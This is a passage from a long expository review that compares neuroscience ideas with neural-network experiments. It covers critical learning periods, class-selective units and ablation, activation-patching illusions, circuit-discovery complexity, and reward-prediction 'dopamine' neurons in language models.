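Animals and people show some of the same differences as networks. Adults adapt to goggles that turn the world upside down, and rearing animals in the dark does less harm than some other kinds of deprivation because it lengthens the critical period. A network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but from blurred pictures it wrongly learns that photographs contain no fine detail. Consistent with this explanation, networks that saw blurred pictures for too long had only smooth first-layer filters, and didn't develop filters for fine detail after the pictures became clear.

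The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was 5% of its starting value. To test whether this decline caused the critical period, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rate. They still found a critical period, though a longer one. But the fixed rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so the result rules out a falling rate as the whole cause but not a low one. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that resetting the rate to its initial value after the deficit greatly reduced the lasting damage, while restarting at 0.001 made it worse, so the damage is permanent only under some training schedules.

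Early blur can also help. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), networks trained only on blurred pictures at first, and the blur then decreased gradually. They performed better on corrupted images than networks that trained on some blurred pictures throughout, but slightly worse on clean ones.

### Fisher information and competition

Achille and colleagues explain the timing with Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output depends on its weights. If the weights change by a small amount δw, the network's output probabilities shift by an amount proportional to

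δwᵀ F δw,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. A weight with a large entry in F matters a lot to the output, while one with a small entry could change with little effect. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the team used the sum of its diagonal.

This sum rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve. Achille and colleagues infer that the network forms its important connections during the rise and afterwards can't easily redistribute them.

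The overall fall is weak evidence for this, because Fisher information also tends to fall when a network becomes confident. For a single sigmoid output unit with an input of 1, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it drops from 0.25 to 0.02 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.98. The results for separate layers are more convincing. When networks were trained on clear images, most of the information was in the middle layers. When the images were blurred, it moved to the top layers. It partly moved back if the images became clear early enough, but not if they became clear after the critical period. Training on upside-down images didn't change the distribution across layers.

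Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, give a simpler explanation, which needs neither a falling learning rate nor nonlinear units. Their network has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Suppose a feature needs a total strength of s, and the pathways currently supply k_a and k_b. With two layers in each pathway and balanced starting weights, k_a grows at a rate proportional to

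k_a × (s − k_a − k_b),

and k_b grows in the same way. The ratio between them therefore stays constant while both are learning. If s is 10 and both start at 0.01, they end at 5 each. Now block pathway b until a reaches 5. The ratio is then 500 to 1, and when b starts learning again it ends at only 0.02. Blocking b after both have reached 5 changes nothing, because no error remains to drive learning. With more layers, the stronger pathway gains even more.

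The model also reproduces a result from animals. Guillery found in 1972 that an animal's deprived eye takes over the part of the visual field where the other eye is damaged. Similarly, when the experimenters permanently removed one feature from the model's open pathway, the pathway that had been blocked learned that feature and no others.

In the two-pathway model, the network's combined output is correct in every case, so the model doesn't explain lost accuracy. To study that loss, Kleinman and colleagues used linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table. When given 2,000 entries, networks with several layers made larger errors if they had first trained for long enough on a table with a more complicated pattern. With 3,000 or 4,000 entries, the early training did no lasting harm. The critical period therefore depended on how much of the early training's effect the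 later data could correct.

### Learning a second language late

Constantinescu and colleagues tested both language effects on two kinds of model, one designed like GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and one designed like RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. They paired English with German, a related language, and with Finnish, an unrelated one. Each language had 600 million tokens, which the models went through six times. The models learned English second in the tests of late learning and first in the tests of forgetting.

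| Schedule | Human counterpart | English learned second | English learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Bilingual from birth | Slightly worse than in the next row | Kept |
| One, then the other | Migrant who loses contact with the first language | Slightly better than in the row above | Almost all lost |
| One, then both | Migrant who keeps using the first language | RoBERTa better than in the row above, GPT-2 worse | Kept |
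| One, then the other with reduced plasticity | Learner after a maturational change | Much worse | Partly kept |

The first two rows show the opposite of what happens in people, who learn a second language better if they start early and don't forget their first if they stop using it late in life. When the team trained the models for 48 passes per language instead of six, the advantage of starting late mostly disappeared, but the models still lost much of their first language, so more experience with it didn't entrench it.

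The comparison isn't entirely fair to the early bilinguals, because a model that has forgotten German can use all its capacity for English, while a bilingual model has to handle both languages. The RoBERTa results partly address this objection. Models trained on one language and then on both retained the first and still did better in English than models trained on both from the start, but they also had more training overall.

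Constantinescu and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. The bilingual GPT-2 models chose the grammatical sentence in about 75% of test pairs, compared with 89% for people, so one could argue that they never learned a language well enough to entrench it. The team also reset the learning rate when the second language began, as is usual when training a finished model on new data. This restored plasticity, much as resetting the rate did in the image networks.

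A speech model gave similar results. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained HuBERT on recordings of parents talking to small children, then switched to another language after 5,000 to 120,000 steps. Models switched later generally distinguished the second language's sounds equally well or better, and forgot more of the first language's. None of them matched a model trained only on the second language. The shortfall was largest after the shortest exposure to the first language, the opposite of what a critical period would produce.

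### Reduced plasticity as an added constraint

To imitate maturation, Constantinescu and colleagues added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation when the second language began. In its usual form the training program minimises

loss on the second language + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of first-language training, and Fᵢ is that weight's Fisher information. The penalty keeps the weights that matter most to the first language from changing much.

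Both human effects then appeared together. The models kept part of their first language and learned the second much less well. Longer training didn't remove the disadvantage, so the penalty limited how much the models could learn, not just how fast. With a larger λ, they kept more of the first language and learned less of the second. The chosen value gave about equal performance in the two.

This shows that a single loss of plasticity could produce both effects. It is only weak evidence that this happens in people, because the penalty is meant to protect old learning and should make new learning somewhat harder. The penalty also took effect in a single step, whereas human plasticity probably declines gradually. For transfer, the second-language effect more clearly belongs with the hypotheses that hold in a network only after someone adds the relevant constraint.

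### Traces of a forgotten language

People adopted from abroad as children may keep traces of a language they can no longer understand. For instance, adults adopted from Korea relearn Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for similar traces in speech-recognition models. They trained each model on French, German or English, then switched abruptly to another of the three. The learning rate never decayed, so a falling rate can't explain any traces that persisted.

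In the main example, a model that switched from German to French soon predicted German text no better than when it received scrambled sound. It ended up almost as accurate in French as a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7% of tokens correct). But when retrained on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than a French-only model. It also needed 13% fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training rather than from having learned two languages.

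The traces were mainly in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers. Replacing these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing later layers did. Representational similarity analysis also showed traces there, but it couldn't clearly distinguish memory of German from the general effect of starting with a related language, because models that had started with English scored nearly as high.

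Plantinga and colleagues conclude that experience should be the default explanation for critical periods, and that anyone who proposes maturation should show what it adds. Their results partly support this by showing that early experience can leave a lasting and useful trace in a system whose plasticity doesn't decline. But the models learned the second language easily, so the study doesn't explain why adults struggle to. It also varied the length of the early exposure but not its timing. To show that timing matters, the team would need to give other models the same amount of German late in training and check whether it left a weaker trace.

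### Damaged input and late input

The image and language results conflict only if "critical period" means the same thing in both. Achille and colleagues gave the network misleading input and tested whether it recovered. Constantinescu and colleagues delayed one language by training on another first, which is normal input and useful preparation. The upside-down pictures more closely resemble a change of language, because they keep the fine detail and change how it is arranged. They did no lasting harm either.

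Plantinga and colleagues suggest that this difference matters because later layers build on the features in early layers, so changing an early feature disrupts everything that depends on it. Blur corrupts those early features. A text model receives ready-made tokens, so learning a new language may require less change to its early layers. Speech models start from sound, but the languages in these studies share many acoustic features.

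The closest human parallel to blurred vision is learning a first language late, rather than a second. Deaf people who learned American Sign Language from birth do better on tests of its grammar than those who started later. Constantinescu and colleagues left this effect out because simulating it would require first training a model on something other than language.

The studies also differ in the learning rate after the switch and in how well later data could repair the damage. A fairer comparison would be to start some language models on scrambled text and others on another language, then train both groups on normal text, with the same learning rate throughout. If scrambled text did lasting harm and the other language didn't, the type of input would be the likely cause.

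The term "critical period" currently covers two hypotheses. The first, that corrupted early input can permanently damage low-level features, transfers to image networks, at least when the later learning rate is low. The second, that a second language becomes harder to learn with age, doesn't transfer to standard language models. These results refute the strong claims that critical periods require innate maturation and that successful language learning requires critical periods.

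### Early training and a model's values

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to the values of AI systems, comparing training to bringing up a child. They argue that developers try to give a model good values after its main training on text, when it may be too late to instill them deeply. They report no experiments testing this proposal.

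Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested a version of the critical-period hypothesis and say that effects of timing in language models "might resemble" critical periods in vision. They added short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, to about a tenth of the training documents. The comments appeared throughout the main training for some models and only near the end for others. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, models trained with the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those given them late. In smaller models the gap was about 4 points. But for resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers, adding the comments late worked as well or slightly better.

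This isn't evidence of an early window, because the "early" models kept seeing the comments until the end. To test for a window, the team would have to confine the same number of comments to the beginning, middle or end of training. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when later chat training used answers in the same style as the comments, so early training didn't settle the models' values by itself. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the advantage, although the models that had seen the comments throughout stayed ahead.

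In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they began adding safety material, such as refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text. With standard text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of training often produced safer models than starting immediately. Starting immediately worked better when the generation method also used the model's own warnings about harmful content to discard unsafe continuations. The models that started later had seen only safe text until then, so the delay, unlike early blur in an image network, didn't expose them to bad examples.

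## Selective neurons, and what exact interventions can settle

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists studied the brain by recording from one neuron at a time with a fine electrode. This made it easy to describe neurons that fire strongly for one kind of stimulus and to overlook those that respond weakly to many. Barrett and colleagues attribute the field's focus on clearly tuned neurons partly to these technical limits. More recent studies suggest that such neurons are fairly uncommon, and that neurons with no clear preference often carry a lot of information about the task, especially in combination.

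The belief that neurons with clear preferences matter most may therefore result partly from the recording method. Artificial networks allow a fairer test because researchers can measure every unit's preferences and how well the network performs without that unit.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. For each unit, they calculated its average activity for each class of image. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, then

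selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit with an average activity of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

A unit with a high score can carry less information than one with a low score. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit's activity is 4 for five of them and 0 for the rest. It scores only 0.38, but its activity halves the number of possible classes, which is 1 bit of information. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1 but provides 0.47 bits on average, because nine times out of ten it is inactive, which rules out only cats. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures information directly. They got similar results.

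A unit can also prefer things other than a class. An edge detector clearly prefers edges, but it responds to them in cats and lorries alike, so its class selectivity is low. The energy theory of single-variable neurons is about preferences for underlying variables, so experiments on class selectivity don't test it directly.

### Removing units from trained networks

Morcos and colleagues ablated units by holding their activity at zero. In convolutional networks, they treated all the copies of one filter as a single unit. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer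 ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the result for overall accuracy but argued that this measure hid damage to particular classes. The study used a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

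The worst-affected class is likely to lose some accuracy by chance. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit switched 5% of each class's images between right and wrong at random, the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 5 percentage points. Accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms fell by much more than this, and these losses fit what the unit responds to.

It is less clear how well selectivity predicts such losses. Zhou and colleagues call the relationship strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, report a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, which they call relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

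Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way cut that class's accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. So each class depends heavily on a few units. But the researchers chose those units for the damage their removal caused rather than for their selectivity, so the result isn't evidence that selective units matter.

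### Removing many units at once

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that removing one unit at a time reveals little, because other units often carry the same information. They ranked units by selectivity, using a measure from information theory, and removed increasing numbers of them, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking. They averaged the results over 35 or 50 networks for each setting.

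Amjad and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that selectivity predicted a unit's importance poorly when they ranked all the units in a network together. But when they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU units, removing the most selective units generally did more damage than removing random ones. They explain the difference as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points, respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. The more selective unit in each layer matters more, but across all four units selectivity seems to make a unit less important.

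This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalisation may account for some of the remaining conflict. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks with batch normalisation.

Results for language are mixed too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses a text-prediction network with a well-known unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing this unit hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. But Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

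### Training for and against selectivity

In the same year, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. They trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × (average selectivity).

The average is over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each value of α. These are the results for an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

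| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with no penalty |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| +5 | Higher | About 25% |

On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost no accuracy when a penalty cut its selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and in the Tiny ImageNet network even the smallest reward lowered it.

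The penalty could have shifted selectivity from single units to linear combinations of units, rather than reducing it overall. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiments show that these networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. They don't show as clearly that the normal amount is harmful. Many penalties improve accuracy on new images by discouraging a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, and the penalty on selectivity may have done the same. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help to settle this. The reward for selectivity is also crude, because a network could earn it by having many units respond most strongly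 to the same class, so its failure doesn't mean that the selective units a network develops unaided are harmful.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is odd that they learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity as a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

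The team then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with α = −20. When the penalty applied from the start, the network did significantly worse throughout training. When it began after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. Consistent with this, ablating selective units in those layers generally did more damage early in training than later.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units begin as a shortcut. Before a network has learned much, it behaves almost linearly and its early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so late layers can pass on crude class signals from early ones. Once better features develop, the network no longer needs the shortcut, but some of the selective units remain. This explanation is speculative, and they say it is still unknown how early selectivity helps training.

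The result also depends on a strong penalty. Setting α = −1 from the start had little effect, and clear damage appeared only at −5 and beyond. A strong penalty at the start could disrupt learning in ways unrelated to class selectivity. When the team switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs. So selectivity may have an early role without having a critical period like the one in the blurred-image experiments, where the damage was permanent.

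### Why ablation and retraining can disagree

Ablating a unit tests whether a trained network relies on it. Retraining with a penalty on selectivity tests whether the same kind of network could have learned the task without selective units. The results can differ: a network may rely on selective units even though it could have learned the task without them, or it may have needed them during learning but no longer rely on them once trained.

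Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever the activities of units a and b add up to more than 0.5, and each unit has an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. Removing unit a doesn't change the network's answers, because unit b alone still exceeds the threshold. Removing both makes the network miss every cat. But a new network trained so that no unit responds only to cats might still recognise them by combining units for fur, whiskers and ears.

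| Ablating selective units | Penalising selectivity in training | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | This network relies on them, but another solution exists |
| Harmless | Harmful | Other units duplicate them, or they mattered only during learning |
| Harmful | Harmful | Networks of this kind need them for the task |
| Harmless | Harmless | They are a by-product |

Together, the bed unit and the Tiny ImageNet results suggest the pattern in the first row, although they come from different networks. Ranadive and colleagues found something like the second row in the early and middle layers, where removing selective units from the trained network did less damage than removing random ones.

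The better test depends on the purpose. Ablating units in a particular model is the better way to learn why that model misclassifies bedrooms, since it doesn't matter that another model could have worked differently. Learning whether selective neurons are necessary for recognising objects requires retraining.

### What full access adds

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes how much full access helps ordinary research. Small recordings are essentially instant because there is no lab work. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and they can build on one another's findings about it.

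Researchers can also create stimuli from scratch. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and changes it step by step to increase a unit's activity. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads might detect the whole head, an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. If the final image shows only an eye, the unit probably detects mainly eyes.

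Because researchers can read a network's weights, they can run an even more demanding test. Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into the model. If the rewritten part works in place of the original, the researchers probably understand what that part does. Barrett and colleagues add that researchers can know every example a network has ever seen, which is impossible for an animal.

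This access speeds up research. Morcos and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2018, Amjad and colleagues responded by April, and Zhou and colleagues responded by June. But the argument went on for years, partly because "important" could mean important for overall accuracy, for one class, within one layer or during early training. Better access doesn't settle which of these meanings applies to the belief borrowed from neuroscience.

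The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* goes further, arguing that methods borrowed from neuroscience run into the same problems in artificial networks as in brains, even though researchers have full access to the network. Some of these problems can be fixed, but others are harder to avoid.

### Backup units and unfamiliar activity

Redundancy can make an important unit look unimportant. In the last hidden layer of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best 100 units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network stopped classifying at all. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one component of a language model, later, normally inactive components could compensate for it.

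Removing groups of units helps, but the researcher has to choose the right groups. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units whose exclusive-or is the class. Neither unit alone provides any information about the class, so a ranking of single units would put both at the bottom, even though together they determine the class.

An ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by putting the network into a state that never occurred in training. The network may then fail even if the missing unit carried nothing useful. Replacing a unit's activity with its average is often less disruptive than setting it to zero, but Morcos and colleagues found that it did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because a ReLU unit is often at exactly zero and may rarely be near its average. Amjad and colleagues also mostly used zero, but in a few cases the average was slightly less damaging.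 Since neither choice is always safer, a result that holds for only one of them is weak.

Synthetic images have a similar weakness. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Comparing synthetic images with the natural images that activate a unit is an easy safeguard.

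### Localisation illusions

Activation patching can create unfamiliar activity even though it inserts activity that the network really produced. Many researchers patch only one direction of a layer's activity, and the patched direction and the rest of the layer's activity can form a combination that the network never produced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can make a layer appear to do something it doesn't do.

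Suppose a layer's activity has two coordinates and is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. Nothing later in the network uses the first coordinate. The second affects the output, but it is zero for both inputs. The layer therefore contributes 0 to the output in both cases.

Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch changes B's activity h_B to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

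The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. But replacing the layer's whole activity with A's would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. The patch used a difference that normally has no effect on the output to activate a pathway that the network wasn't using. A researcher who saw only the patch's result might wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the difference between A and B to the output.

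Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

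One reply is that the direction isn't illusory, because the layer represents the difference between A and B twice, with opposite effects on the output. In the example, the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) both distinguish A from B, and their effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description but find it implausible as a general account, because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate a feature would contain such a cancelling pair. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a layer to represent something. For predicting what the model does on ordinary inputs, Makelov and colleagues have the better case, since the pathway does nothing until someone patches it.

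Comparing each patch with a patch of the whole layer is useful but not decisive. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that they consider genuine and supported with further experiments on the mechanism. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. The same paper explains that checking for unusually large activity won't reliably expose the illusion, because a patch along one direction never moves the activity further than a patch of the whole layer would.

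The illusion also affects attempts to edit facts in a language model. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that researchers could change a fact by editing weights in a layer where it apparently wasn't stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so an edit can work by creating a new pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the original fact.

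### Simplified descriptions and new data

Researchers often summarise thousands of units by a few directions that capture most of the variation in their activity. *Trading places* warns that such a summary can describe a model well on its training data but fail on a new kind of data. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, one direction could summarise both "cow" and "grass" without losing anything. But when a photograph shows a cow on a beach, without grass, that summary can't describe what the model does.

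Single units pose the same risk. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021, discussed by Makelov and colleagues) interpreted neurons in language models by the text that activated them most, and different collections of text led to conflicting interpretations. Full access to the network helps here, because a researcher can repeat the analysis on new data within hours. The best test uses data chosen to separate things that usually occur together. But no set of tests can cover every future input, so an interpretation is reliable only for the kinds of data on which someone has checked it.

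### The number of possible interventions

Since units can compensate for each other, a complete search would have to try every combination. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of units.

*Trading places* reports that the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially in the worst case, even if the search is cleverer than trying all of these combinations. It also reports that settling for an approximate understanding doesn't remove the difficulty. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the complexity of such searches in a 2025 paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

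The main reply is that a worst-case result covers every network, including ones built to be as confusing as possible. Trained networks may be much easier. Zhou and colleagues, for example, chose at each step the unit whose removal did the most damage. Picking ten units from a layer of 256 this way takes about 2,500 trials, even though there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of ten, and the groups they found mattered a great deal. In a language model, ranking units by estimated influence was enough to find the 200 or so behind verb agreement.

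But shortcuts like these aren't guaranteed to find the best or the only circuit. A search that removes one unit at a time would miss the duplicated cat detectors, because removing either one alone has no effect. Some work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), aims to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees. For now, the complexity results are a good reason to doubt claims that a circuit is complete, but a much weaker reason to doubt that particular units contribute to a behaviour.

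### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. The simulation gave them every connection among the chip's 3,510 transistors and the state of each one. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

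They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any of the rest stopped one or two of the games. Transistors carry out simple operations that many programs use, such as part of an addition, so it would be misleading to follow the usual logic of lesion studies and call one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". The finding would probably not generalise to other games.

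Analysing the wiring was no more successful. An algorithm for finding cell types sorted the transistors into several groups with different patterns of connection, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Some groups matched real roles, such as storing the chip's state. But the analysis did not show how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is what an engineering student would count as understanding it.

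Unlike a brain or a trained network, the chip was designed by people and has little redundancy, so almost half its transistors are essential for every game. In Morcos's and Zhou's networks, removing one unit usually makes little difference to overall accuracy. The games were also a poor choice for a lesion study, since each uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but that isolating one function is extremely difficult in a brain.

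This is often easier with a network, because researchers can write inputs that differ in only one respect. The study is therefore less discouraging for interpretability than for neuroscience, but it still shows that a specific effect isn't enough to identify a function. The bed unit is a better case than the Donkey Kong transistor because two kinds of evidence agree: the unit responds to pictures of beds, and removing it mainly harms classes where beds matter. For other units, the two can disagree. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* notes that the class that suffers isn't always the one the unit prefers.

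### Which tests to run first

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a vague claim about selective neurons falsifiable. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" predicts nothing definite. A stronger version predicts that removing curve-selective units will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a rival hypothesis. If the network relies on mixtures of units, removing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than removing single units.

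With a prediction like this, a researcher can start with the cheapest tests and move on to the expensive ones only if the hypothesis survives:

1. Record the units' activity on two different datasets, and in the same network with random weights. This takes one pass through the data for each recording. If the preference changes with the dataset, the description of the unit is wrong or incomplete.
2. Ablate single units and compare them with random units from the same layer, looking at each class or type of input separately. This takes one pass per unit. Studies that ablate "value neurons" in language models need the same comparison.
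3. Ablate groups of units and directions, using both zero and average activity. If removing single units did nothing, this shows whether others were backing them up.
4. Patch activity between inputs that differ in one respect, and compare the result with patching the whole layer. The computing cost is low, but tracing how the effect reaches the output can take weeks of a researcher's time.
5. Retrain small networks with the property penalised, from several sets of starting weights and with the penalty starting at different times. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property should serve as a control.
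6. Vary the architecture, the training target and the other training choices, as in the sweep of grid-cell networks. This can take thousands of training runs, so it makes sense only for a claim about networks in general.

The order of the tests changes if the claim is about learning. Recording and ablating a finished network wouldn't have revealed that selectivity matters mainly in the first epoch. Saving copies of the network during training takes few resources and lets the researcher run the first four tests at each stage before deciding whether to retrain.

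## "Value" and "dopamine" neurons in language models

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections elsewhere in the brain change. When an animal gets juice it didn't expect, these neurons fire a short burst. If a light reliably comes before the juice, the burst gradually shifts to the light, and the juice no longer causes one. If the juice then doesn't come, the neurons pause at about the time it was due. *Timing and expectation of reward* reports that juice that comes early still causes a burst, and that no pause follows at the usual time. Dopamine neurons therefore signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

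*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that language models contain "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", which together form a "reward subsystem". The dopamine signal in a brain drives learning, but a language model's weights stop changing once training ends, so the names alone don't show that a hypothesis about brains has transferred.

### The temporal-difference error

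Temporal-difference learning gives the dopamine pattern a precise form. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* defines the error at step t as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and V(t) is the value, the future reward the animal predicts at that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

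Suppose there are three steps: waiting, seeing a light, and the moment when juice worth 1 is due. If γ is 0.9 and all the values are 0 before learning, the only error at first is when the juice arrives. After learning, the values are about 0, 0.9 and 1. The value of waiting stays near 0 because the light comes at random times.

| | Waiting → light | Light → juice due | Juice due |
|---|---|---|---|
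| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = +0.81 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +0.81 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The table reproduces the burst at unexpected juice, the shift to the light and the pause. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that dopamine responses in monkeys also closely matched the size of the error in one experiment with a longer sequence of steps.

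The error changes the values. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trial raises the value of the juice step from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the light is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the light gains value even though no reward comes at that step. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes the brain's dopamine signal as a teaching signal of this kind, which updates predictions of reward.

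Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they have less room to signal that an outcome was worse than expected than that it was better. A neuron that normally fires five times a second could add twenty spikes but remove only five. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that this asymmetry can make average activity ramp up before an uncertain reward, a pattern that others had interpreted as a signal of uncertainty. The coordinates of a language model's residual stream can be negative, so there is no reason to expect the same asymmetry there. However, any system that learns values through temporal-difference learning has to calculate the prediction error.

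### Who does the learning in a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a common last stage of training, a program calculates rewards for good answers and uses them to adjust the model's weights. The model doesn't need to represent the reward for this to work. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) makes this point about a maze experiment described below. Once people are using the model, its weights normally stay fixed.

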